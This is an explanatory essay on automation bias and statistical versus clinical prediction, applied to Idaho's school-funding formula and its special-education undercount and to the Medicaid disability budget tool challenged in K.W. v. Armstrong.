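# Over-trust in algorithmic decision tools: automation bias and two Idaho budget formulas

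## What automation bias is, and when following a formula is reasonable

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary information too little. A driver shows it when her navigation app routes her down a street and she turns in despite a sign at the corner marking the street as closed. The app's map may have been out of date, but her bias was in letting the route outweigh the sign, which was better information. The same thing can happen to a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, a judge reading a risk score or a caseworker reading a computed budget, and in those cases the harm falls mostly on somebody else.

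### The terms and their origin

A decision aid is a formula, score or AI system that gives a recommendation to the person making a decision. The driver made an error of commission, which means following a wrong recommendation. An error of omission means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A pharmacist makes this error if she trusts her software to warn of dangerous combinations, sees no warning, and hands over two drugs that she knows are dangerous together.

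Complacency often precedes such errors. It is a lapse of attention in which a person stops monitoring a system because it has worked well so far. A night nurse who stops checking on a patient because the bedside monitor has been quiet for weeks is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong.

Over-reliance means accepting a decision aid's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A radiologist over-relies when she signs off a scan that software has wrongly cleared, and under-relies when she dismisses a correct alert as a false alarm. Both terms describe what a person did with a particular output, whatever the reason.

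Algorithm aversion is the habit of avoiding an algorithm's advice even though it is more accurate than the alternative. For example, a shop manager might see a sales forecast miss once and go back to her own worse guesses. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described the pattern in 2015, and in 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported on people who preferred algorithmic judgement to human judgement. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, an overview of the human choices behind algorithmic decision support, cites both and concludes that aversion is not general. He also cites a review of decision support in clinics, where practitioners used the system on average in only 34.2% of the events where they could have. Some of that must be lack of time or need, but it still fits badly with the idea that people defer to a computer whenever one is available.

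The term automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work of flying, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how this affected pilots' decisions. They described automation bias as a shortcut in which the pilot relies on the automated cue instead of vigilantly checking the other instruments. The distinction between errors of commission and omission also comes from their work. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of helpful automation "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how people will perform around it. Correcting misuse can lead to disuse, and the reverse. For example, a pilot who learns to distrust a warning light will sooner or later ignore a true warning.

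### The case for formulas

In the prediction tasks that psychologists have studied most, people generally do not do better without a formula, so deferring to one is harder to condemn.

In 1954 the Minnesota psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinical prediction, in which a specialist weighs the facts about a person in her head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table built on past outcomes combines them. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, stresses how narrow Meehl's question was. The data are fixed, there are few possible outcomes (the parolee reoffends or does not, the applicant passes law school or fails), and the methods are compared on how accurately they predict.

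In the earliest comparison, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable for each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, without weighting the factors. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success on parole and markedly worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also made no prediction for a sizeable fraction of the men, while the tally covered everyone. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades after interviewing each student and reading test results and an eight-page personal form. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high-school record did about as well for women and better for men. By 1954 there were about twenty such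 studies, and the statistical method at least equalled the specialists in every one.

Grove later led a meta-analysis, published in full in 2000, that pooled all the studies he and his colleagues could find. It covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with 617 comparisons. The team counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was of some practical size, such as 60% correct against 50%. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. The formula never had more data than the clinicians, who in most studies had all of its data and more. Grove and Meehl found no common feature, such as a field or profession, that explained the eight exceptions. The clinicians' experience also made little difference.

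They would also favor the formula when the two methods tie, because a formula is generally cheaper to run. A reader can reject this argument about cost. On accuracy alone, nearly half of the studies give no strong reason to prefer either method. But at least for these tasks, the studies do rule out a general presumption that the expert knows better.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that a formula can be useful even if its weights are crude. A linear model is a weighted sum of the inputs. In a "proper" one, the weights are fitted to past outcomes. In an "improper" one, they are set by a cruder method, such as intuition, a random draw or counting every input equally. Dawes used the test scores, college grades and college selectivity of graduate students at the University of Oregon to predict how the faculty would later rate them. On students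 outside the fitting sample, predictions from fitted weights correlated .38 with the ratings (0 is no relation, 1 a perfect one). Equal weights gave .48. The admissions committee's own judgements correlated .19 with the ratings, but that figure is weak evidence because it covers only 23 of the 111 students.

The Oregon result was one of five that Dawes had collected with his colleague Bernard Corrigan. The numbers below are correlations between prediction and outcome.

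| Prediction task | Human judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| First-year grades, Illinois students judging | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| First-year grades, Oregon students judging | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

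The "model of the judges" is a formula fitted to the judges' own past answers and then used in their place. It beat the judges every time. The formulas in the random-weights column did about as well, although only the direction of each input was fixed (higher grades count in favour, say) and the size of its weight was left to chance. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from picking sensible inputs and adding them up the same way for every case, rather than from capturing the judges' skill in weighing them. The exact weights matter less than one would think. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at .80.

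Dawes concluded that people should choose and code the information and a formula should combine it, because people are good at the first task and bad at the second. He cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease in which expert doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features coded by the same doctors did.

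A formula with crude weights can still be reasonable to use if its inputs are handled carefully. Dawes put his inputs on a common scale before weighting them equally. He warned that without this step the sum is meaningless, since a test score in the hundreds would swamp a grade average of 3.7. His approach is compatible with Grove and Meehl's report that, across their 136 studies, fitted weights did best and plain unweighted sums of raw scores did less well, because raw scores have not been put on a common scale.

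Meehl's record supports formulas that predict an outcome and that someone has checked against that outcome, but not formulas in general. Recht separates statistical predictions from the wider class of mechanical rules, which includes rules that predict nothing, such as the income threshold for a tax credit. A rule that allots money cannot be accurate or inaccurate until someone specifies what the allotment is meant to estimate.

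### Right on average, wrong in a recognisable case

Recht thinks that formulas win Meehl's contest almost by definition, and his reason also explains when a person ought to overrule one. Suppose that a method makes a prediction pᵢ for each of N people, that yᵢ is what then happens to each, and that S scores the match. The method's grade is its average score:

S_avg = (1/N) Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

For people whose recorded data are identical, the best prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them. If it occurs 90% of the time, predicting it for everyone is right 90% of the time, and nobody using the same data can expect to do better, provided that the future resembles the past. Fitting a formula to past rates is an attempt to find this best prediction. If both sides agree to judge predictions by their average accuracy, the specialist can beat the formula only by knowing something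 that isn't in the data.

Sometimes a person knows something relevant that the formula leaves out. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. The 90% figure doesn't account for the broken leg, so anyone who knows about it should disregard the figure. But people tend to see too many such exceptions. CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on research papers, quotes a 1989 *Science* article by Dawes and co-authors: "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

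A hospital in Ann Arbor used a formula by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg to tell neurosis from psychosis. The formula had outperformed clinicians at the same task, and Dawes knew of no judge who did better. The hospital stopped using it because it "made obvious errors". It very likely did, but the staff's own errors would have been more numerous, and harder to see because nobody was listing them.

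Suppose a formula answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer who overrules it in 20 cases picked at random will typically turn 18 right answers into wrong ones and correct 2 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 74%. Her overruling improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks.

Suppose a formula gets 90 of 100 cases right, and two reviewers each overrule it in ten. One overrules the ten wrong results and ends with 100 right answers. The other overrules ten correct results and ends with 80. Both agreed with the formula 90% of the time, so the agreement rate can't distinguish an excellent reviewer from a harmful one. It also can't show whether a reviewer who accepts all 100 results was careless. She may never have opened the files, or she may have read every page and found no reason to overrule the formula. To tell these cases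 apart, an investigator has to know which outputs were wrong and what other information the reviewer had seen, or could easily have seen, when she accepted them. If nothing within her reach pointed to an error, she over-relied on the formula in the sense that she accepted a wrong output, but she didn't show automation bias, because she had no contrary information to underweight.

Grove and Meehl consider it an evasion to recommend using both the formula and the expert, because when the equation and the committee disagree about the same applicant, somebody has to choose. Meyer reports as a fairly consistent finding that a person with an aid does no better than whichever of the two is better alone. He adds that giving an aid to less knowledgeable users can produce worse results than automating the decision outright. Human review is therefore no safeguard in itself, but it helps if the reviewer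 can recognise the exceptions and leaves the other cases alone.

### Three arrangements of formula and decider

Everything above assumes a person who receives an output, may have other information, and makes the decision. Governments and firms also use formulas without such a person.

A doctor given a suggested diagnosis and a judge given a risk score can both overrule the decision aid. The definition of automation bias applies directly to these cases, because we can ask what they saw and how they weighed it. But they must be able to overrule the aid in practice. If staff have four minutes for each file, or must defend every departure from the score to a supervisor, the aid may decide nearly every case even if the manual allows staff to overrule it.

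In another arrangement, an agency uses a formula to calculate a figure and mails it to the recipient, and the figure takes effect unless the recipient appeals. Idaho set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities in roughly this way. Human judgement is applied only on appeal, so recipients have to notice mistakes themselves, though they may have no idea how the agency arrived at the number. A hearing officer who upheld the figure against good evidence could be showing automation bias. The far larger number of uncontested results are not evidence of it, because no one weighed those figures against other evidence.

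A binding formula takes effect by law or rule, so no official decides the individual case. Idaho uses one to distribute money to its schools. The clerk who enters the figures has no recommendation to accept or reject, and a reviewer can only check the arithmetic. If the outcome is bad, the cause is what the formula leaves out and the choices of the legislators and administrators who wrote or kept it. They may have trusted the formula too much, but showing this requires evidence of what they knew and when, in addition to the formula's errors. "Abuse" is probably the closest of Parasuraman and Riley's terms, since it concerns the decision to automate rather than anyone's response to a screen.

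## How Idaho's school-funding formula misses special-education need

Idaho funds its public schools by a binding formula that dates from 1994. The formula governs the largest distribution in the state budget, $2.8 billion in tax revenue according to *Little remains a big question mark in the K-12 funding formula debate* (Richert, 2026). Districts report their attendance, and the state calculates their payments from its tables without judging what each district needs. For special education, the state mostly assumes that a fixed share of pupils receive it instead of counting them, and the assumed share is about half the real one.

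### From attendance to dollars

The calculation begins with average daily attendance, which a school finds by adding up the days each pupil was physically present and dividing by the number of days it was in session. *Idaho Public School Funding*, the Idaho Department of Education's short manual on the formula, describes two such counts. One runs from the first day of school to the first Friday in November and determines the money for salaries and benefits. The other uses the best 28 weeks of the year and determines the discretionary money, which a district may spend as it likes.

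Idaho funds schools by attendance, so a school with 1,000 pupils enrolled and 920 present on a typical day gets money for 920. *Some Texas lawmakers want to tie education funding to enrollment* (Zeeble, 2026) reports that six states, including Idaho and Texas, use this method. A Dallas school trustee complained to Zeeble that a district has to staff every class and run its buses however many pupils are absent. But Texas's education commissioner told his state board that chronic absenteeism is higher in schools funded by enrolment. That is some reason to keep paying by attendance, although the schools under the two systems may differ in other ways that explain the gap.

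The state then divides a district's attendance by a divisor to get its number of support units. A support unit is roughly the cost of running one classroom, so the divisor works like a class size. The Idaho Legislature sets the divisors in section 33-1002 of the state code, *Educational support program*. The Idaho Department of Education estimated that a support unit was worth about $154,000 on average in the 2025–26 school year. Dividing that figure by the divisor gives the money one pupil brings in.

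| Pupils in attendance | Divisor | Money per pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten (41 or more pupils) | 40 | $3,850 |
| Grades 1–3, where primary attendance is 300 or more | 20 | $7,700 |
| Grades 4–6, where primary attendance is 300 or more | 23 | $6,700 |
| Grades 7–12, where attendance is 750 or more | 18.5 | $8,325 |
| Special education (14 or more pupils) | 14.5 | $10,620 |
| Alternative schools (12 or more pupils) | 12 | $12,830 |

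Most of a unit's value is money for staff. Each unit entitles a district to money for 1.021 teachers, 0.079 specialists such as counsellors, 0.075 administrators and 0.375 other employees. The state pays for teachers according to their place on a salary ladder, so a unit is worth more in a district with experienced staff. The $154,000 figure is therefore an average.

The state calculates discretionary funding per support unit by subtracting salaries and a long list of special programmes from the legislature's total appropriation, then dividing the remainder by the number of support units statewide. So if one district gains a unit and the legislature adds no money, each unit in the other districts is worth slightly less.

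The formula gives smaller schools smaller divisors, because a teacher costs the same whether the class has nine pupils or twenty. Very small schools get a guaranteed minimum. Under the statute's table, a district with 50 pupils in grades 7 to 12 receives eight units, worth about $1.2 million at the average value, or nearly $25,000 per pupil. A large district receives a third of that per pupil.

### A fixed share in place of a count

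The assumed shares of special-education pupils are in section 400 of the State Board of Education's *Rules Governing Administration*, part of the Idaho Administrative Rules, rather than in the statute or the manual. For kindergarten to grade 6, the state takes the fall enrolment, subtracts children who live in residential facilities, and multiplies the rest by 0.06. For grades 7 to 12, it multiplies by 0.055. It then adds back the residential children, along with those in juvenile detention, and divides the total by the special-education divisor of 14.5. It also subtracts these pupils from the regular count so that it doesn't fund any child twice.

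This differs from the statute, under which the state should divide the attendance of "students with disabilities approved for inclusion in the exceptional child program", which seems to mean a count of actual pupils. The legislature's nonpartisan Office of Performance Evaluations, which studies state programmes, similarly found in 2016 that the rule contradicts the statute and supersedes it in practice. So the best-known fault of the 1994 formula lies in how the state carries out the law, and perhaps not in the law itself.

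State officials told ProPublica that the formula's percentages were never adequate and that they don't know how lawmakers first arrived at them. Idaho Education News' *Idaho’s public school funding fails to account for high-need students, report finds* describes the percentages as "U.S. Census-based", but this may be a misunderstanding. In school finance, a "census-based" formula usually bases special-education funding on a flat share of total enrolment, not on the national census.

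One advantage of a flat share is that a district can't raise its income by diagnosing more pupils, as it could if the state paid for each pupil with a diagnosis. This supports using the same share everywhere, but it doesn't explain why the share should be 6%. The same rule also already counts preschool children individually, funding districts according to the hours and minutes of special education each child receives.

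The Office of Performance Evaluations found in 2025 that the real share is 11.5% statewide. It varies from 5% in some districts to 24% in others. The formula's average is therefore too low, and correcting it would still leave the formula using the same share for districts with very different needs.

### Two districts with 1,000 pupils each

Consider two districts that each have 1,000 primary pupils, spread evenly over grades 1 to 6, with perfect attendance and staff of average experience. Ashton has 60 pupils in special education and Birch has 160. (Both districts are invented.)

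The state counts 6% of each district's 1,000 pupils, or 60, as special-education pupils. Dividing 60 by 14.5 gives 4.14 support units. The other 940 count as regular pupils, half in grades 1 to 3 and half in grades 4 to 6. Dividing 470 by 20 gives 23.5 units for the lower grades, and dividing 470 by 23 gives 20.43 for the upper grades. Each district gets 48.07 units in total, worth about $7.4 million, of which roughly $640,000 is for special education. That is $10,620 per special-education pupil in Ashton and about $4,000 in Birch.

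The state still funds Birch's other 100 special-education pupils, but as regular pupils. If it counted all 160 as special-education pupils, Birch would get 11.03 special-education units. With fewer regular pupils, its regular units would fall to 39.26, for a total of 50.29. The gain of 2.22 units, or about $340,000, is small for 100 pupils with disabilities. It would pay for a little over two more teachers and less than one aide.

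The state could instead recalibrate the formula, using newer data to raise the flat share from 6% to 11.5%. The formula would then credit each district with 115 special-education pupils.

| Way of counting | Ashton (60 pupils in special education) | Birch (160 pupils in special education) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 6%, as now | 48.07 units, $7.40 million | 48.07 units, $7.40 million |
| Flat 11.5% | 49.30 units, $7.59 million | 49.30 units, $7.59 million |
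| Actual pupils | 48.07 units, $7.40 million | 50.29 units, $7.74 million |

Recalibration gives each district about $190,000 more, including Ashton, whose count had no shortfall. It does not narrow the gap between what Birch and its neighbour can spend on each special-education pupil. To narrow that gap, the state needs the actual number of special-education pupils in each district, or a measure that tracks it.

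Calculating a district's payment under Idaho's formula requires five tables of divisors, eight size bands for primary schools alone, minimum units, two attendance periods, a salary ladder and a list of special programmes that runs from (a) to (t). Almost all of this detail describes the district's size, the grades it teaches and the people it employs. For most special-education pupils, the formula accounts for need only by multiplying enrolment by a constant, which adds no information about need beyond enrolment itself. The problem is therefore closer to a missing input than to a bad weight. Dawes found that crude weights can work surprisingly well, but each of his inputs gave some information about the person.

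### What the legislature's evaluators found

The first evaluation came in December 2016. The Idaho Office of Performance Evaluations' *Distribution of State Funds for K–12 Public Education* (2016) estimated that the special-education formula missed four in ten pupils who received special education in fiscal 2015. Welch, Grange and Thomas (2016), who presented the results to lawmakers, explained that these pupils counted as regular pupils and brought in $46 million, none of it earmarked for special education. At the special-education divisor they would have brought in $60 million, so the undercount reduced funding by $14 million a year.

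The same evaluation put total spending related to special education at $294 million and estimated that 86% of it did not depend on assessed need or the actual cost of services. Only about half of the $294 million passed through the state's support units, so the 86% figure does not measure the state formula alone, though it has been used that way in the debate. Another $51 million was federal money for school-age pupils, three-quarters of which was based on funding levels from 17 years earlier. About $50 million came from local and other sources. Welch and colleagues classed only one stream as based on need, a $2.2 million payment for pupils with emotional disturbance, which was less than 1% of the total.

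Idaho Education News at the time quoted the report's remark on the 6% and 5.5%: "No explanation for these low percentages is offered in administrative rule". The evaluators recommended that the education department and the legislature regularly review how they distribute money, revise it to fit current needs, and phase in any large change over several years. As Kruesi noted for the Associated Press, the evaluators did not review the formulas for teacher pay or discretionary money, which together make up most of the education budget.

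A legislative oversight committee of four Republicans and four Democrats requested the second evaluation, which reached lawmakers in March 2025. The Idaho Office of Performance Evaluations had already observed in a note on its plans, *K-12 Funding and Resources* (2024), that the formulas take no account of high-needs pupils, living costs or the local tax base. The evaluation's main finding was a gap of $82.2 million in special-education funding for fiscal 2023. According to Idaho Education News, 81 of the 110 districts with complete data spent more on special education than the state gave them for it. Small and remote districts tended to have higher shares of special-education pupils, so the flat share disadvantages them most.

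The two evaluations' figures, $14 million and $82.2 million, measure different things, so they don't show that the problem grew. The $14 million is what the state's formula would have paid if it had counted every pupil. Dailyfly's *Critchfield requests $50 million special ed budget increase* describes the $82.2 million as the gap between state and federal special-education funding and what local programmes need. That gap also reflects how little the formula pays for the pupils it does count and how little the federal government contributes. Congress promised in 1975 to cover 40% of the extra cost of special education, and Idaho gets about half of that.

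This kind of gap is also an imperfect measure of need. A poor district that can't hire a speech therapist spends nothing on one, so its unmet need may never appear in its accounts. A district that runs its programme wastefully will look needier than it is. The estimate also leaves out charter schools, which state officials say would make it larger. The undercount has clearly worsened since 2016. The special-education share has risen from about 10% of pupils to 11.5%, while the formula still assumes an average of 5.8%, so about half of these pupils are now outside the special-education count, up from four in ten.

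The shortage affects pupils partly through staffing. Disability advocates told ProPublica that districts struggle to attract specialists and special-education teachers who know the law well, and that staff with high caseloads have less time to write education plans and carry them out. Districts can also cover the shortfall from their general budgets or ask local taxpayers for more, so the support that two children with the same disability receive may depend on how much their neighbours can pay.

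### Weighted funding and the rural objection

The main alternative is a weighted per-pupil formula, which neighbouring Oregon, Nevada, Utah and Montana all use. In its simplest form, a district with N pupils, of whom n are in special education, receives

payment = b × (N + w × n)

where b is the base amount for every pupil and w is the extra weight for a pupil in special education. Oregon funds special-education pupils at 1.73 times the general rate, so its w is 0.73. With a base of $7,200, about what an ordinary primary pupil brings in under Idaho's formula, Birch would get $526,000 more than Ashton. With Utah's multiplier of 2.43 it would get just over $1 million more.

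Idaho's multiplier is 1.2, lower than any of its neighbours'. The undercount probably explains much of why it is so low. In grades 1 to 12 of a large district, a counted special-education pupil brings in 1.3 to 1.6 times as much funding as a regular pupil, while an uncounted one brings in the regular amount. If half of special-education pupils are uncounted, the average is around 1.2.

The case for weights is partly about fairness and partly about clarity. Debbie Critchfield, the state superintendent of schools, says that they allow a more targeted and transparent budget. A parent could look up the weight for a child with a disability and argue that it is too low, which is hard to do with a divisor of 14.5 and a percentage in an administrative rule. *Modernizing School Finance in Idaho*, published by the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours market solutions, also recommends weights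 and an end to funding by attendance. But it recommends providing the money without restrictions on how districts spend it, so a district could collect the extra money for Birch's pupils and spend it on something else.

In 2025 Critchfield backed Senate Bill 1096, which would have applied weights for special education, English learners, poverty and other needs to the discretionary money, about $400 million of a $3.3 billion budget. Weighting only that eighth would have had about an eighth of the effect of weighting the whole budget, so even with Oregon's multiplier the bill would have given Birch only about $64,000 more than Ashton. A competing bill by Representative Wendy Horman would have moved the same money to a per-pupil formula, but left the weights for later and set aside $14.2 million to protect rural districts.

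Rural superintendents objected that a school's costs don't fall in proportion to its enrolment. If a school of 100 loses five pupils, it still needs the same building, bus route and nearly all its teachers. Jeff Gee, who runs the Ririe district, argued that the bill's weight for small districts did not account for how sharply costs per pupil rise as enrolment falls. The weight also stopped at 600 pupils, which excluded Ririe, with 644. The Senate then replaced the cutoff with a gradual curve.

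The objection is a good one against that bill and any formula that simply multiplies pupils by a base amount, but not against weights for need. A state can pay extra for both small schools and children with disabilities, and the evaluators concluded that either type of formula can do this. The rural position is awkward because rural districts often have the highest shares of special-education pupils, so a well-made formula could help them. But the present formula gives the 23 smallest districts an average of $13,744 per pupil, against $7,196 in the 32 largest. A superintendent who knows what his district gets under the current tables has good reason to be wary of a replacement whose weights the legislature can change every year.

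### Why more inputs are not enough

Adding weights or data to a formula doesn't guarantee that funding will match need. Washington State funds special-education pupils at 2.06 times the general rate, far above Idaho. Yet its legislative auditors concluded in *Performance Audit of Special Education* (Radostitz, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) that the state's funding does not reflect the variation in pupils' needs or in what districts spend. Some Washington districts receive nearly four times as much state money per special-education pupil as others.

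Nevada tried a more elaborate approach to the related problem of deciding which pupils are at risk and should bring in extra money. In 2023 it adopted a machine-learning score that uses 75 inputs to estimate a pupil's prospects of graduating. The score uses far more information than Idaho's single percentage, but a child's chance of graduating doesn't measure the cost of teaching her. For example, a girl from a poor family might be doing well because her school pays for tutoring. An accurate score would rate her as likely to graduate, and if the state then withdrew the money, the school might have to stop the tutoring.

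A score also needs a cutoff, below which a pupil counts as at risk. Moving the cutoff can add or remove thousands of pupils even if the children and the inputs stay the same, and a government short of money has a reason to set it low. So a formula with 75 inputs can still contain a number that matters as much as Idaho's 6% and is harder for a parent or legislator to find. Idaho would gain more from adding one input, the number of pupils who actually receive special education, because it directly affects the cost the money is meant to cover.

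### From the 2025 defeat to the 2027 session

Neither of the 2025 reforms became law. Critchfield's bill passed the Senate but stalled in the House, and the Senate narrowly rejected a separate $3 million fund for pupils who might need a full-time aide. Dailyfly reported that Critchfield then asked for a $50 million increase for special education.

In 2026 the legislature created a special-education fund for high-needs pupils and approved $5 million for it, a tenth of what Critchfield had requested. She assembled the money from leftover funds and interest in two of her department's accounts. The fund reimburses districts for costs above $30,000 for a single pupil, so a district that spends $45,000 on a pupil can claim $15,000. At $15,000 a claim, the fund would run out after 333 pupils. Unlike the formula, it takes account of each pupil's actual costs, but it covers only the most expensive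 cases and only about 6% of the gap the evaluators found.

In September 2026 Critchfield requested $1.7 million for the fund's second year, because that was all the two accounts still held. Her one large new request was $20 million in discretionary money, Richert (2026) reports in *Critchfield requests high-needs budget cut, focuses instead on K-12 funding formula*. She told Richert (2026), in *I didn’t want to compete with myself*, that the $20 million could be used in the first year of a new formula and cushion schools that would lose money under it. "I'd rather ask for something that I believe we can get to," she said. In a statement carried by Idaho News 6's *Idaho seeks $20M for schools*, she called for a formula that would end the need for "one-time asks and constant negotiation".

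Districts have many other uses for the $20 million. The state has kept discretionary funding nearly flat for three years, and districts also owe much of a $13 million shortfall in a trust that pays for their employees' health care. More importantly, Idaho distributes discretionary money by support units. Unless the legislature also changes the formula, Ashton and Birch would receive equal shares of the new money.

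By November 2026 Critchfield had won re-election and made the rewrite her top priority for the session opening in January 2027. The state's school boards had passed three resolutions to change the formula, each with at least 95% support. In one, they ask for full special-education funding and payment by enrolment. In another, they say the present formula breaches the state constitution, which requires a "general, uniform and thorough" school system. Any rewrite needs the agreement of Governor Brad Little, who has so far supported paying by attendance. Richert reports that Little has not committed himself.

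### Whether this is over-trust

Idaho used a faulty school-funding formula for three decades, and children went without the support they needed. But it is hard to identify anyone whose automation bias caused this. The clerks only apply the formula, and a school can't appeal its share on the grounds that it has more disabled pupils than the formula assumes.

Lawmakers had better information by 12 December 2016 at the latest, when the oversight committee heard the first evaluation. The committee studying the formula heard it the next day, according to Idaho Legislature meeting records. They also questioned the formula itself. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1186* (2019) proposed replacing it with student-based funding. Lawmakers amended the code section containing the divisors in 2017, 2018, 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026, but kept the fixed share. Representative Horman had requested the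 2016 review, so she almost certainly knew of the problem when her 2025 bill postponed the weights.

The reasons people gave publicly were about money and politics. Maxine Bell, co-chair of the budget committee in 2016, said special education would be hard to fix in state law because so much of the funding was federal. Rural superintendents feared losses, and Little wanted to keep an incentive for attendance. A correction also costs money. Without a larger appropriation, each support unit the state adds for a district like Birch reduces the discretionary money for all the others, and legislators from the districts that would lose can vote against the change. No lawmaker or official quoted in press coverage of this debate defends 6% as an accurate estimate, though someone who trusted the figure would probably do so.

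The years before 2016 are less clear. When Bell saw the evaluation, she said she had not realised the system was so complex, though she had more to do with the budget than almost anyone in the legislature. About $85 million of special-education spending did not appear in statewide reports. Some lawmakers may well have assumed that a formula with so many tables must account for disability somewhere. That would be a kind of over-trust, although it would be hard to distinguish from never having looked. Ignorance is a much weaker explanation after 2016, and weaker still after the second evaluation. Idaho Education News' *Analysis: Through inaction, the Legislature makes Idaho’s special education crisis even worse* criticised lawmakers in 2025 for putting the problem off for another year when they had the hard numbers they say they look for.

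The formula may still have made inaction easier. Legislators voted on a statewide total, and a percentage in an administrative rule determined how it was divided, so no legislator had to vote to give Birch $4,000 for each special-education pupil and Ashton $10,620.

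## How a spreadsheet set disability budgets in Idaho

Idaho Medicaid pays for the daily support of about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. They qualify for care in an institution but live at home or in the community, which can cost the state less. Each year the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare sets the most that Medicaid will spend on each person's services, which is that person's budget. In 2011, Courthouse News reported, the department changed how it determined these benefits, and many budgets fell sharply. Unlike a shortfall under the school formula, which is spread over a whole district, an error in the Medicaid budget tool fell on one person, who might need help to eat or use the toilet.

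People began calling Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, to say that the state had cut their assistance by 20 or 30%. He expected a simple case in which the state would explain the cuts. Instead, the state replied that the formula was a trade secret, he told Stanley (2017) in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*. Officials later offered to show the formula to the 12 residents involved if they promised to keep it confidential, the Associated Press (2016) reported, but the residents refused.

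The lawsuit is named for the initials of one participant and for Richard Armstrong, then the department's director. It began in January 2012, according to the ACLU of Idaho's web page *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Eppink recalls that Judge B. Lynn Winmill ordered the state to disclose the formula within a couple of weeks. Winmill also stopped the cuts. The plaintiffs had alleged reductions of up to 40%, and his injunction restored about $30 million a year, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. That is around $8,000 per participant. His March 2014 *Memorandum Decision and Order* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho extended the protection to everyone in the programme.

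### From ticked boxes to a dollar figure

Winmill described the tool most fully in his main ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). A contractor's assessor visits the participant, usually with a guardian or relative present, and looks at any medical records. She then ticks boxes on a six-page form about the person's needs and circumstances, including disability, medication, hearing, mobility and living situation. For toileting, she chooses between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support".

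She copies the answers into an electronic form, and the software attaches a dollar amount to each one. "Total support" with toileting adds more than "assistance" does. The assessor describes the need but has no say in what it is worth. The budget B is a sum:

B = c + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ

Here c is a starting amount, which the department calls the constant, and each a is the amount for one answer, which can be negative. The calculation for K.C., one of the plaintiffs, began like this in 2011–12:

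| Step | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $24,476.75 | $24,476.75 |
| Age | −$3,190.68 | $21,286.07 |
| Living situation | +$8,881.87 | $30,167.94 |

K.C.'s other answers then raised or lowered the total. After the assessor filled in every field, the software put the final figure into a notice for the participant.

This is a linear model, and it divides the work between assessor and formula as Dawes recommended. The method is attractive to a state that would otherwise negotiate thousands of separate budgets. But the individual amounts are harder to interpret than the toileting example suggests. In a model fitted to past records, an amount like the $3,190.68 deducted for K.C.'s age normally reflects an average difference between people of different ages whose other answers are the same. It doesn't mean that her age itself makes her support cheaper, and an amount that is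 accurate for the group on average can still be badly wrong for her.

According to Midpage, a legal database, the department changed the tool's weights, variables and constant in July 2011. A participant could therefore give the same answers as the year before and get a lower budget. The notices didn't explain why. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found them inadequate for that reason and upheld the injunction.

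Mistakes could happen before the software ran. The assessor also scored a 20-page booklet, the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised, which covers tasks such as copying a circle or asking for food at the table, and behaviour such as breaking things. She added up the points page by page and copied the totals by hand onto three worksheets. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

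### What the department built the tool from

The department started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Of those left, 643 had a Medicaid number that was not in the department's systems. Hundreds had incomplete or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one participant, and 243 had obviously incomplete totals for the claims Medicaid had paid.

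| Stage | Records | Share of the original 3,512 |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 3,512 | 100% |
| Left after the first discard | about 2,212 | 63% |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 | 28% |
| Usable by the software | 733 | 21% |

The software rejected 265 of the records that staff loaded, and they did not find out why at the time. A later analysis showed that the records were missing crucial assessment data. Winmill wrote that 66% of the original sample went unused, but he appears to have counted from the 2,212 records left after the first discard. The department left out 79% of the full 3,512.

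The state argued that discarding the faulty records didn't matter because the final sample was still statistically adequate. That could be true, since throwing out a bad record is better than using it, and 733 good ones might be enough to fit a formula of this kind. But Winmill answered that so many known errors were a sign of unknown errors and poor quality control.

A large sample protects only against chance error. If the people whose records went missing differ from the rest, the formula's budget amounts will be off however many records remain. Derrick Snow, the department's principal research analyst, found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, which he attributed to a change in record-keeping there. If support costs more in that region than elsewhere, a tool built mainly on other regions' records will tend to set budgets there too low.

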